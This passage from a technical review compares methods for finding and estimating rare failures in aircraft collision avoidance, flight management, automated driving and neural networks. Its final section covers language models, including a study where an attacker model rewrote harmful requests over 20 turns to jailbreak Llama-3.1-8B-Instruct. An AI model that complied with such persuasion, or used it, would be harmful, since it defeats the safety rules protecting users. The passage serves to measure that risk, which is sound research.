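The three-aircraft search also found a flaw in how the aircraft coordinate. The systems on each pair of aircraft exchange messages so that one climbs while the other descends. Normally, an aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others stays level, and the others fly around it. In the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and all three systems issued instructions to fly at the same vertical rate, so the aircraft converged without gaining vertical separation. The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and both they and the TCAS developers were working on it.

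### Densities are not probabilities

Lee and colleagues report a density for each failure they describe, such as 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ for the three-aircraft case above and 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ for one two-aircraft case. They call these figures an unnormalised measure of likelihood, so the second does not mean that the failure occurs once in 3,700 encounters.

A density is a probability per unit of the variable, so its value depends on the choice of units. Expressing one pilot's vertical rate in feet per second instead of feet per minute would multiply a run's density by 60 for every second in which the pilot chooses that rate freely. Over 20 such seconds, the density would grow by a factor of about 4 × 10³⁵, but the encounter would be no more common.

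Densities can still rank two runs from the same starting state if the runs have equal lengths and the same commands vary in both. Comparisons between encounters are less reliable because the density of a 48-second run is a product of more factors than that of a 36-second run, and the density leaves out the probability of the starting state. Lee and colleagues use these figures to describe some failures as more likely than others, even though the encounters had different starting states and lengths.

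The chance of failure also depends on how many similar runs fail. A manoeuvre that causes a collision over a wide range of turn rates is more dangerous than one that requires a precise rate, even if the most likely failing run has the same probability density in both cases.

### ACAS X compared with TCAS

Lee and colleagues also looked for encounters in which ACAS X fails and TCAS does not. They ran two copies of the simulator side by side, one for each system, with the same seeds. The pilots in both copies fly identically until the two systems issue different advisories. The adversary's score rises when the ACAS X aircraft come close and falls when the TCAS aircraft do.

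Lee and colleagues searched 2,700 starting states with 3,000 runs each and kept the ten best-scoring runs from each search. Of these 27,000 runs, 28 contained a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. They then swapped the systems and repeated the experiment, which produced 39 runs in which only TCAS had a near mid-air collision. They find it reassuring that this agrees with random simulations, in which ACAS X was also safer.

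The search results alone are weak evidence for that conclusion. They include 28 ACAS X failures and 39 TCAS failures, and a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in five if each failure were equally likely to come from either system. The failures are also not independent, since several came from the same encounter. The ACAS X failures came from 10 starting states and the TCAS failures from 22, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 20. Neither count estimates a failure rate, because both depend on how well the search worked.

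The individual cases are more informative because they show where each system is weak. In one, an aircraft climbed at more than 80 feet per second while turning, and TCAS prevented the near mid-air collision by alerting both pilots earlier than ACAS X did. ACAS X waits longer to reduce unnecessary alerts, which gives pilots less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast. On one set of 293,101 simulated encounters, it alerted 121,267 aircraft, compared with 252,656 for TCAS.

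In one TCAS failure, two aircraft approached head-on at nearly the same altitude, and TCAS issued its advisories just as they crossed in altitude. Following the advisories brought them closer together. TCAS then reversed its instructions, but the pilots did not respond until the aircraft had crossed a second time, and the aircraft collided or nearly collided as they crossed a third time. ACAS X issued its advisories slightly earlier and did not change them.

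### Flight plans for a trajectory predictor

Moss, Lee and colleagues (2020) compared methods on a different kind of aviation software in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems*. A flight management system guides an airliner along a route defined by waypoints, and its trajectory predictor calculates the exact path. Moss and colleagues tested the predictor of a commercial system still in development and counted a failure when the length it gave for a turn differed by more than 10 feet from the length implied by the turn's radius and angle.

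Each run tested a flight plan from San Francisco to Los Angeles with 12 randomly placed waypoints. Each waypoint had a direction and distance from the previous one, a wind direction and a wind speed, so a plan contained 48 random numbers. The tree search built each plan one waypoint at a time and ran the predictor only at the end, because the predictor needs the complete plan. Every method had 5,000 runs.

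| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure |
|---|---|---|
| Routes drawn from a navigation database | 0 | none |
| Random flight plans | 5 | run 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | run 249 |
| Adaptive stress testing | 4,394 | run 61 |

The cross-entropy method repeatedly adjusts its sampling distribution to resemble its best runs so far. Moss and colleagues also started it with waypoints much closer together than those in the random plans.

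The 4,394 failures represent a smaller number of distinct faults, because once the search finds a failure, it varies that run to find more likely versions. Moss and colleagues acknowledge that some of the results differ only slightly. In many of the failures, the plan contained the same waypoint twice in a row. The search also found failures that the other methods missed, in which two waypoints were close together but not identical.

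Random testing was enough to show that the predictor could fail, since about one random plan in 1,000 led to a failure. The guided search found its first failure at run 61 and random testing at run 128, but with only one trial of each method, the difference could be luck. Until about run 500, the search behaved much like random testing, and Moss and colleagues conclude that the miss distance was a noisy guide. They report that the search's failures were about 13 times as likely as the random ones, but this figure is doubtful because their formula divides one logarithm by another, which does not give a likelihood ratio.

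None of the real routes sampled from the navigation database caused a failure. This is limited reassurance, because 5,000 runs without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 0.06%, which is close to the 0.1% rate for random plans.

### Cars and pedestrians

Experiments on automated driving often compare guided methods with one another and leave out random testing. Koren and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing*, used the crosswalk simulation described at the start, in which a car approaches a pedestrian. The adversary lost 100,000 points for each safe run, plus 10,000 for every metre between the car and the pedestrian. It also lost points for unlikely disturbances, based on the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a disturbance is from its average in standard deviations. The total penalty for the most likely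 collision they found was about 92 points, so a collision always scored better than a miss.

Koren and Kochenderfer wanted to cover a range of starting states, defined by the pedestrian's position in two directions, the car's position and the speeds of both. Splitting the range of each value in half gives 32 regions. They ran most of the methods separately from the centre of each region, and also trained a single neural network on starting states drawn from the whole range. All the methods except tree search use neural networks to choose the disturbances.

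| Method | Regions with a collision, out of 32 | Cost of the likeliest collision |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 21 | 145.80 |
| Network that sees the simulator's state | 29 | 139.38 |
| Network with a memory of its earlier choices | 30 | 125.51 |
| One network for the whole range, tested at the centres | 25 | 98.85 |
| The same network, tested at many points in each region | 32 | 91.67 |

A lower cost means a more likely collision. The most likely collision did not start from any of the 32 centres, so even a perfect search from those points would have missed it. A finer grid soon requires much more computation, since three values per dimension would mean 243 separate searches. A failed search also does not prove that a region has no collisions. Tree search found none in 11 regions, but the network for the whole range found one in every region. However, that network had an advantage because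 it could try several starting states in each region and keep the best.

Detailed simulators of sensors and traffic can be so slow that even a guided search takes too long. In 2021, Mark Koren, Ahmed Nassar and Mykel Kochenderfer proposed finding a failure in a fast, simplified simulator and then adapting it to the detailed one. They used the backward algorithm, which trains a neural network from one example. Sitorus and colleagues list this algorithm among the established search strategies for adaptive stress testing.

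The same disturbances may not cause a crash in the detailed simulator, because the car brakes slightly differently or the time steps are shorter. Training therefore starts from a point just before the crash in the example, where only a few more choices matter. Once the network can cause a failure from there, training moves to an earlier point, and this repeats until it starts from the beginning. Koren, Nassar and Kochenderfer reported that this took far fewer steps of the detailed simulator than running adaptive stress testing there from the start. They compared two guided methods, so their results do not show how random runs would have performed.

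### Benchmarks where random runs keep up

Falsification researchers compare their tools in an annual competition called ARCH-COMP. Each benchmark pairs a simulated machine, such as a car with an automatic transmission, with properties it should satisfy. The tester may vary the inputs, such as the throttle and the brake, within fixed ranges, and tries to violate a property in as few runs as possible. Most tools guide their search with a robustness score, the margin by which a run satisfies the property. If the engine speed must stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute and peaks at 4,600, the margin is 150.

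*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes the usual rules for comparing tools. Each tool makes ten attempts per property, with up to 1,500 runs per attempt. The results give the number of successful attempts and the average number of runs they took. This average can leave out the work done in training. Corso and colleagues note that the most successful tool in 2019 needed only one run on some benchmarks, but only after training.

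*Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) gave each method 50 trials of up to 300 runs. Random testing found a violation of the engine-speed property in all 50 trials, but it did not succeed in every trial on any other benchmark. Random testing is this reliable when violations are common. If one random input in 20 violates a property, the chance of missing every violation in 300 runs is about two in ten million, and a guided search can save only a few runs.

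Random testing can also beat a guided search that relies on inaccurate predictions. *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) tested a tool that trains one neural network to predict the robustness of an input and another to generate inputs with low predicted robustness. The tool was significantly better than random testing on four benchmarks, but significantly worse on AFC27, a fuel control benchmark. Random testing also did better on an F-16 aircraft benchmark, finding a violation in 3 of 50 trials, which the study attributes to chance. According to the study, the tool is more effective than random testing only if its predictions are accurate for inputs that come close to a violation.

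Random testing does not always do best on AFC27. In the 2018 experiments, a tree search that started with simple inputs and gradually refined them performed much better than random testing. The two studies may have used different settings, but the contrast suggests that the result depends on how well the guidance suits the problem as well as on how rare the violations are.

*Mosaic* (2023) compared four methods of testing systems controlled by neural networks, running 30 trials of each on 16 problems. Random testing was the weakest, and the paper's own guided method was best on 13 problems. On some of the other three, a variant that explored at random and then refined the most promising inputs did better, because the full method used more of its runs to look for suspicious regions.

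These benchmarks are weak evidence about mature systems, because competitions need problems that at least some tools can solve within about a thousand runs. If random testing finds a violation in half of its 300-run trials, about one random input in 430 violates the property. Failures in a certified aircraft system are far rarer, and the advantage of a good search grows as failures become rarer.

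### A formula for when guidance helps

Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, give a condition under which guidance increases the chance of finding a failure. Their tool uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates data by removing noise step by step. They train it on random simulator runs to produce realistic inputs together with the behaviour they would cause. A second network learns a score S, which should be higher for runs closer to failure.

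The tool then samples each run with a weight of e^(βS), where β sets the strength of the guidance. If p is the share of failures without guidance, the share with guidance is

p × M_F / (p × M_F + (1 − p) × M_S)

where M_F is the average weight of the failing runs and M_S that of the safe ones. Suppose one run in 10,000 fails, and failing runs have 148 times the average weight of safe ones. The share of failures then rises to about one in 68. If the averages are equal, guidance changes nothing, and if failing runs have a lower average weight, guidance makes failures harder to find than random testing does.

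For some of the competition's properties, the robustness score gives no direction in which to search. One of them requires the transmission to stay in each gear for at least 2.5 seconds after selecting it. Many different inputs produce the same score because a gear is either engaged or not. Khandait and colleagues' tool never found a violation for first or fourth gear. FReaK, which fits a simplified model to the system and calculates promising inputs from it, found one in every attempt, in fewer than nine runs on average.

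The new tool did better on a simulation of five cars following one another. For the property that neighbouring cars always stay more than 7.5 units apart, it found a violation in all ten attempts, after 10 to 18 runs on average, compared with 110.5 for FReaK. The new tool's count excludes the 4,000 random runs used to train the diffusion model, which other properties of the same system can share. Khandait and colleagues did not include a random baseline, so it is unclear whether some of those 4,000 runs had already violated the property.

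The run budgets also differed. Khandait and colleagues stopped their own searches after 34 to 46 runs and took FReaK's results from the competition report. On one car-following property, FReaK succeeded in all ten attempts but needed 176.7 runs on average, while their tool succeeded in at most three out of ten. Their tool might have succeeded more often with more runs.

They gave both tools the same budget of 216 runs on a new benchmark in which a tractor with a trailer has to reach a goal. The property states that the tractor never reaches the goal, so a "failure" is a successful manoeuvre. Their tool succeeded in every attempt in all six settings, while FReaK succeeded in only some attempts in four of them. Their tool could use a detailed score for progress towards the goal, whereas FReaK was limited to the formal property, so the score may explain much of the difference.

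### Searches that find nothing

Adaptive stress testing found no near mid-air collision in 82 of the 100 two-aircraft encounters. Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether these encounters were safe under all the allowed disturbances or the search missed a failure. Their tree search converges to the best-scoring run as the number of runs grows without limit, but this does not show how close the search is after 2,000 runs.

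In the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, one property of the automatic transmission requires the car to stay below 120 miles per hour for the first 20 seconds. Khandait and colleagues tried six versions of their tool on this property, ten times each, and none of the 60 attempts found a violation. FReaK found a violation in every attempt, in about five runs on average.

Random testing that finds no failure still gives an upper bound on the failure probability. After 2,000 independent runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that the probability is below about 0.15%. The runs of a guided search depend on one another and do not follow the disturbance model, so the same calculation does not apply. A thorough guided search that finds no failure may reassure an engineer who knows that it has found similar failures before, but it does not provide a failure probability.

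### How the score affects the failures found

The score that guides a search affects which failures it finds. In the aircraft tests, the score uses the straight-line distance between the aircraft, which does not exactly match the definition of a near mid-air collision. Two aircraft 400 feet apart horizontally and 50 feet apart vertically are in a near mid-air collision, although the distance between them is 403 feet. If one passes 110 feet directly above the other, the run counts as safe. The score therefore steers the search towards small distances in every direction, although near mid-air collisions can also occur at larger horizontal distances.

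*Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (Du and Driggs-Campbell, 2023) shows how much the choice of score can matter. The paper tests a neural network that drives on a simulated three-lane motorway. The adversary controlled the eight nearest vehicles, each with five possible actions, which gave 390,625 combinations at every step. One version of the score used the distance to the car in front, and the other also used a network trained on people's judgements of which situations were dangerous.

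Du and Driggs-Campbell then applied Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formulas for safe driving, to the crashes that each version found. In one of two starting situations, the median share of time steps with unsafe behaviour was 21% with the first score and 32% with the second. The searches gave different impressions of how the same driving software fails in the same situation.

The disturbance model matters too, because it determines which failures count as likely. Du and Driggs-Campbell had no suitable probabilities for discrete actions such as changing lanes, so their search did not rank failures by likelihood. Lee and colleagues had a detailed model of pilots, but it overstated how often they make sudden manoeuvres. They judged that all 28 cases in which only ACAS X failed would be rare in operation. In one case, the aircraft started in positions that real aircraft might never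 reach.

Testers can penalise the adversary for implausible behaviour. In their ship tests, Sitorus and colleagues rewarded the adversary for sending other ships towards a collision but discouraged abrupt changes of course. This makes the results more realistic, but the search could miss a failure that occurs only when a ship turns abruptly.

Finding a failure also does not show whether developers should fix it. Lee and colleagues point out that ACAS X could prevent more collisions caused by sudden manoeuvres if it intervened earlier, but it would then issue more alerts in encounters that would have ended safely anyway. To decide whether earlier intervention is worthwhile, its designers need to know how often such manoeuvres happen, which the search does not measure.

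## Experiments in estimating low failure rates from fewer runs

Unlike guided search, two families of methods estimate the probability of a rare failure, and they need far fewer runs than random testing. In importance sampling, the tester makes dangerous disturbances more common in the simulation and then corrects the estimate to account for the change. In subset simulation, also called splitting, the tester breaks one rare event into a chain of fairly common ones.

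### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester does not draw scenarios from the disturbance model p(x). Instead, they come from another distribution, q(x), in which dangerous scenarios are more frequent. A safe run scores 0. A failing run scores its likelihood ratio, p(x)/q(x), which is small if q made that scenario much more frequent than it should be. The average score over n runs is the estimate:

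failure probability ≈ (1/n) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i ends in failure and 0 otherwise. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021) presents this formula alongside the one for random testing.

Suppose the car ahead of an automated car brakes hard in one run out of 10,000, and the automated car crashes in a tenth of those runs and in no others. The failure probability is then 10⁻⁵, and random testing would take ten million runs to estimate it with a relative error of 10%. If the tester instead makes the car ahead brake hard in half of the runs, each crash is weighted by the likelihood ratio 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. In 2,000 runs there are about 1,000 with hard braking and about 100 crashes, so the estimate is 100 × 0.0002/2,000, which is 10⁻⁵. The relative error depends on the number of crashes, which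 is about 100 with either method, so it is again about 10%, with 5,000 times fewer runs.

If q produced only failing scenarios, in their natural proportions, every likelihood ratio would equal the failure probability, so a single run would give that probability exactly. However, constructing this ideal q requires already knowing the failure probability. Monteiro and colleagues note that many methods approximate the ideal q using failing runs they have already generated.

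If q can produce every failing scenario that the disturbance model allows, the estimate is correct on average over many repetitions of the whole test, but a tester normally runs the test only once.

### Simulated traffic that provokes crashes

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) applied importance sampling to automated driving. The disturbances are the manoeuvres of the surrounding cars. Every tenth of a second, each car takes one of 33 actions (31 accelerations and a lane change to either side). The natural probability of each action comes from recordings of real traffic.

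In the test environment, almost all cars behave naturally almost all the time. At each step, a measure of how likely a crash is in the next second or so identifies the most dangerous car and its most dangerous manoeuvre. A neural network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre. If a car would naturally cut in with a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the network raises this to 1 in 10, a cut-in multiplies the run's likelihood ratio by 0.001. Steps at which every car follows its natural probabilities leave the ratio unchanged.

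Feng and colleagues trained the network to make the estimate vary as little as possible. Each crash lowers the network's reward in proportion to the product of two likelihood ratios, so training favors crashes with small ratios. To deal with the curse of rarity, they trained only on critical moments, which removed 99.78% of the time steps on a two-lane highway.

To validate the method, they compared it with random testing on 400-metre drives along that highway. In 234 million random runs, the simulated automated car crashed at a rate of 1.58 × 10⁻⁷ per run. In 3.15 million runs with the trained traffic, it crashed 20,000 times as often per run. After weighting, the total crash rate and the rate for each type of crash matched those from random testing within the precision of the test. By these figures, the random runs included only about 37 crashes, so the comparison could miss an error of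 up to about a quarter in the total rate and a larger one for any single type of crash.

Feng and colleagues stopped each test once the 90% confidence interval had narrowed to within 30% of the estimate on either side. The table shows how many runs each test took.

| Setting | Random runs | Runs with trained traffic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
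| Three-lane highway, 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 times |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Roundabout in Germany | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | about 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | about 180,000 times |

On the two-lane highway, crashes became 20,000 times as frequent, but the number of runs needed fell by a factor of only 2,100. The crashes had unequal weights, so the test needed about 290 of them to match the precision of 30 equally weighted crashes.

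In the last two rows, a real car running Autoware, an open-source driving system, drove on a physical track while a simulator fed it virtual traffic. These are the largest reductions in the table but also the least certain, because nobody can drive a real car through 25 million tests to check the estimate. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* gives the saving as a factor of one thousand in its headline and as 99.99% of test miles, a factor of ten thousand, in its text. A direct comparison supports only the factor of one thousand.

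The disturbances in these tests are the movements of other vehicles on different road layouts. Feng and colleagues did not vary the weather, for example, though they expect the method could include it.

### Failures that the sampling never reaches

Importance sampling can give a badly wrong estimate if the tester doesn't know one of the ways the system fails. Suppose the car in the hard-braking example also crashes when low sun blinds its camera, which happens in 5 of every 100,000 runs, regardless of braking. The true failure probability is then 6 × 10⁻⁵. About 1,000 of the 2,000 runs have no hard braking, and the chance that any of them contains a low-sun crash is about 5%.

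In the other 95% of cases, the tester sees only the hard-braking crashes. The estimate is then 10⁻⁵, six times too low, but the computed relative error is still 10% because the tester calculates it from the same runs. If a low-sun crash does occur, its likelihood ratio of about 2 raises the estimate to about 10⁻³, 17 times too high. The estimates are correct on average, but nearly every one is wrong by a large factor.

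In one version of their training, Feng and colleagues had the network learn from traffic that it controlled itself. The resulting test environment gave a crash rate that was too low, even though crashes had become more frequent during training, an apparent sign of progress. They solved this by generating the training data with a fixed policy that kept exploring.

A tester can also miss failures by misjudging how the system behaves. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) studied test environments built around a surrogate, a simple driver model that stands in for the car under test. These environments concentrate on situations that are dangerous for the surrogate. In an overtaking simulation where the surrogate drove more conservatively than the car, the estimated crash rate never converged to the rate from random testing,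 because the environment could leave out situations that were dangerous only for the car.

Yang and colleagues solved the problem for all three cars they tested by mixing three surrogates with normal, aggressive and conservative driving styles. With equal shares, the mixture matched the crash rates from random testing in 27 to 36 times fewer runs. Adjusting the shares to each car during testing raised the reduction to 43 to 46 times. One of the cars was identical to one of the surrogates, which made it an easy case, but the method also worked for a car controlled by a neural network.

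The proof that the adjustment converges assumes that the surrogates together cover every situation in which the car could crash. A tester cannot check this assumption in advance for a black-box system.

### A guarantee against missed failures

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derived a limit on the failure probability that holds even if the tester has overlooked some failures. They use a defensive mixture, in which a share α of the runs comes from a distribution focused on suspected failures and the rest comes from the ordinary disturbance model. No likelihood ratio can then exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With probability at least 1 − β, the true failure probability is no more than

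m + √(2V ln(2/β)/N) + 7W ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1))

where N is the number of runs, m is the average score and V is the variance of the scores.

The hard-braking example is a defensive mixture with α = 0.5 and W = 2. After 2,000 runs, the last term alone is 0.0086 at 95% confidence. The guaranteed limit is therefore nearly 0.9%, about 860 times the estimate of 10⁻⁵. The limit is this high because only about half of the runs could have revealed a failure that the tester did not suspect. Unlike the 10% error, the limit remains valid when the low-sun crashes exist.

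For very rare failures, this guarantee doesn't reduce the number of runs. Because W is always greater than 1, the last term takes at least 8.6 million runs to fall below 10⁻⁶, however well the tester has guessed where the failures are. Random testing supports the same limit after three million runs without a failure.

The method is more useful when failures are fairly common and the tester wants a tight limit. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on sets of starting states that a simplified model had classified as safe. In one experiment, the model assumed that a following car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car braked at only 3. In 100 million random runs from starting states in the set, 0.845% ended in a collision. As the number of runs, N, grew, the gap between the limit and this value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, compared with 1/√N for random testing.

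The other experiment involved a quadrotor drone that had to stay between two heights. With a million runs and a one-in-a-million chance of error, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 1.38% on the failure probability, and random testing gave 1.43%. The reference value from 100 million random runs was 1.37%. The region of suspected failures missed some actual failures, but the bound still held because 85% of the runs came from the ordinary distribution. Using so many ordinary runs also kept the improvement over random testing small.

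### Splitting one rare event into common ones

Subset simulation doesn't require the tester to guess where the failures are. It needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure, such as the miss distance between two aircraft. Suppose a near mid-air collision has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The tester proceeds as follows:

1. Run N random scenarios and find the distance that separates the closest tenth from the rest, for example 3,000 feet.
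2. Generate N scenarios in which the aircraft all pass within 3,000 feet. To do this, take a surviving scenario, change its disturbances slightly and run it again. Keep the new version if the aircraft still pass within 3,000 feet, but accept a version that the disturbance model makes less likely only part of the time. Otherwise, keep the old one.
3. Find the distance that separates the closest tenth of these scenarios, and repeat until the closest tenth are near mid-air collisions.

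If F₁, F₂ and so on are the events of passing within each successive distance, and F₆ is the failure itself, then

failure probability = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F₆ | F₅) = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ among scenarios in which F₁ happens.

To estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, subset simulation uses six steps, each estimating a probability of 0.1. With N independent runs per step, the squared relative error of one step is 0.9/(0.1N), or 9/N, and the squared errors of the six steps add up to about 54/N. For a total relative error of 10%, 54/N must equal 0.01, so each step needs 5,400 runs and the whole procedure needs 32,400. Random testing would need about 100 million. For 10⁻⁹, subset simulation needs nine steps of 8,100 runs, or 72,900 in total, compared with 100 billion random runs.

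These figures are for the ideal case, in which the runs within a step are independent. In practice, the scenarios are modified copies of one another, so they provide less information than independent runs would. If four of them provide as much information as one independent run, the total for a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ rises to about 130,000 runs, which is still almost 800 times fewer than random testing needs.

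The method can lose a whole group of failures in an early step. Suppose nine out of ten near mid-air collisions occur because the software suddenly reverses an advisory when two aircraft are about to pass at a safe distance. Slightly different encounters without the reversal have large miss distances, so none of them is likely to survive the first step, and the later steps explore only the remaining tenth of the failures. The estimate is then about 10⁻⁷ instead of the true rate of 10⁻⁶, and the computed error may still be only 10%.

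Subset simulation can also overestimate the failure rate. In *SCARCE*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested it on a neural network that reads handwritten digits. The disturbances were small random changes to the images, and a change counted as a failure if it altered the network's answer. A million random changes to each of 100 images gave an average failure probability of 0.403%. Subset simulation with a conventional score gave 0.964%, more than twice as much. Wang and colleagues attribute the overestimate to a loose threshold, which counted inputs as failures too early.

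Their own method, SCARCE, replaces the conventional score with one learned from examples. A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the score measures how close that list is to the lists for known failures. Five versions of the score gave average failure-rate estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%, and used about 50% to 60% more runs than the conventional method.

The digit test shows that the choice of score matters a great deal, but its failures were not rare. Random testing can measure a probability of 0.4% to within 10% in 25,000 runs. SCARCE also needs examples of failures to learn from, and the developers of a mature safety-critical system may have none.

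Subset simulation has also been applied to automated driving. *From Research to Practice*, a 2026 review by Song, Nouri and colleagues of methods for testing driving systems, includes SuS&ApMCMC (Ji and colleagues, 2025), whose name suggests subset simulation with a Markov chain method for generating the modified scenarios. It starts from recordings of real cars following one another, varies how the vehicles behave and produces rare scenarios in which a failure is likely. Song and colleagues classify it as a way to generate critical scenarios, so its inclusion is not evidence that it measures crash rates accurately.

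### Many disturbances at once

The number of runs needed for random testing does not depend on the number of disturbances, but importance sampling and subset simulation become harder as that number grows. According to Feng and colleagues, the variance of most importance sampling methods increases exponentially with the number of variables.

The growth is exponential because the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor for each disturbance value. Suppose a scenario contains 300 numbers, each from a normal distribution, and only the first affects whether the system fails. A tester who doesn't know this shifts all 300 by 0.3 standard deviations in the direction that seems dangerous. The 299 irrelevant shifts multiply the average squared score by e^(0.09 × 299), or about 5 × 10¹¹, and the number of runs needed for a given precision rises by roughly the same factor.

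In a typical run, the factors from the 299 irrelevant numbers multiply to about one millionth. This product averages 1 only because it is enormous in a few extremely rare runs. A test without any of those runs gives an estimate that is far too low, and the tester is unlikely to notice because the computed error is also far too small.

Feng and colleagues avoided much of this problem by changing the behaviour of only one car at critical moments. The simulation may contain thousands of random choices, but only a few affect the likelihood ratio. This works when crashes depend on a few manoeuvres. A crash that requires many slightly unusual manoeuvres by several cars would be harder to produce. Feng and colleagues say that the method extends easily to several adversarial cars, but they used only one at a time when estimating crash rates.

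The difficulty in subset simulation is generating the modified scenarios. Breaz, Munoz Zuniga and colleagues (2026), in *A new gradient-free active subspace estimation method*, point out that this kind of sampling can converge slowly when there are many inputs. If each modification changes too much, the tester discards most new scenarios because they fall outside the required distance. If it changes too little, the new scenarios remain close to the ones they came from, and the procedure is more likely to stay in one failure region and miss the others.

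Testers can run fewer simulations by training a fast statistical model to predict the simulator's output, but training also gets harder with more inputs. Breaz and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that the number of training runs is at most the square of the number of inputs, which is up to 90,000 runs for 300 inputs.

The output of many simulators depends mainly on a few combinations of their inputs. Breaz and colleagues look for these combinations by fitting a model, finding the directions in which its output changes fastest, and refitting it in coordinates aligned with those directions. They repeat this until the directions stop changing, then use the result to choose where to sample. The method reduced the number of simulations needed for a precise estimate on test functions and industrial problems. They warn that a poor first model can bias the later steps. If the first runs miss the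 combination of inputs that causes a failure, later runs may concentrate on the wrong directions.

### Rare outputs of language models

For a language model, the disturbances are the prompts that users write. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) can receive 10⁵⁰ different prompts of only ten tokens, so nobody can test them all. Random testing can also miss rare harmful answers. If one prompt in a million leads to a harmful answer, a test with 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of finding such a prompt, but a service that answers a billion prompts a day would give about a thousand harmful answers in that time.

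*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues, proposes a way to predict such answers. It uses each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to that prompt with the behaviour in question. Testers can measure this more finely than by counting harmful answers, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of that answer, even if the model has never produced it.

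As Wang and colleagues describe it, the method uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with the largest values in a sample, to fit a scaling law that predicts how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of prompts. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁵·⁶, so the exponent has shrunk by 30%. If it shrinks by another 30% with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of a million will have an elicitation probability of about 1%, and the harmful answer will probably appear once users repeat or vary that prompt.

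Jones and colleagues reported that their forecasts held for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested. This extrapolation is much shorter than the eleven orders of magnitude in Butler and Finelli's work, but it depends on a similar assumption, that the trend continues. It also assumes that users write the same kinds of prompts as the testers. If a new trick spread among users after release, the distribution of prompts would change and the forecast would no longer apply.

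Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton used importance sampling to estimate how often a language model produces a particular token. Wang and colleagues point out that the tester has to retune the sampling distribution for each behaviour.

SCARCE estimates a different quantity, the chance that a model breaks its safety rules when a small share η of its users are trying to make it do so. Wang and colleagues used 2,016 requests, about half of them harmful. A language model from the Qwen family rewrote each request over 20 turns to persuade the target, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to comply. An answer counted as a jailbreak (a successful attempt to get around the safety rules) if a third model, Llama Guard, gave it more than an 80% chance of being unsafe.

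The score comes from Llama Guard's internal activations. Because the score does not separate jailbreaks perfectly from other answers, SCARCE first estimates the probability of a high-scoring region and then corrects it:

P(jailbreak) = P(region) × precision/recall

Precision is the share of answers in the region that are jailbreaks, and recall is the share of all jailbreaks that fall in the region. Suppose one answer in 10,000 lies in the region, 80% of the answers there are jailbreaks, and the region contains a quarter of all jailbreaks. The estimated jailbreak rate is then 10⁻⁴ × 0.8/0.25, or 3.2 × 10⁻⁴.

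For values of η between 0.1% and 10%, the best version of the score differed from the reference by 2.6% on average. The score that Wang and colleagues carried over from the digit experiment was off by 56.6%. When they tried the best score on a different type of attack, the error was about 42% with the original correction factor and 2.93% after they recalculated the factor from labelled examples of the new attack. A tester would therefore need a new set of labelled jailbreaks for each new type of attack.

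The reference had an average uncertainty of 27.9%, so an estimate that agreed with it to within 2.6% was not necessarily within 2.6% of the truth. The events were also not rare in the data, since attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time. Wang and colleagues obtained the low probabilities by multiplying these rates by η, which gives between 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ at η = 0.1%. This calculation requires only counting jailbreaks and multiplying.

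The multiplication assumes that ordinary users contribute almost nothing. If one in 10,000 of their prompts led to a harmful answer, they would add about 10⁻⁴ to the total, as much as the attackers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they scaled the attack rate and did not model how a real population of users behaves.

They also proved a guarantee for SCARCE that holds even if the tester stops early, provided that no step overestimates its probability on average. With 95% confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the probability it is meant to measure. The theorem does not limit how far the true probability could exceed the estimate, which is what a developer needs to know when deciding whether to release a model. For example, the estimate could be too low because the labelled examples omit a type of jailbreak, and the guarantee would still hold.

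## What operating records and practitioners report

The failure rates in the last two sections depend on simulators, and most also depend on a disturbance model. Records of systems in use avoid this dependence because real users and traffic supply the disturbances. However, these records contain only the failures that people noticed and wrote down.

### How many conditions a fault needs

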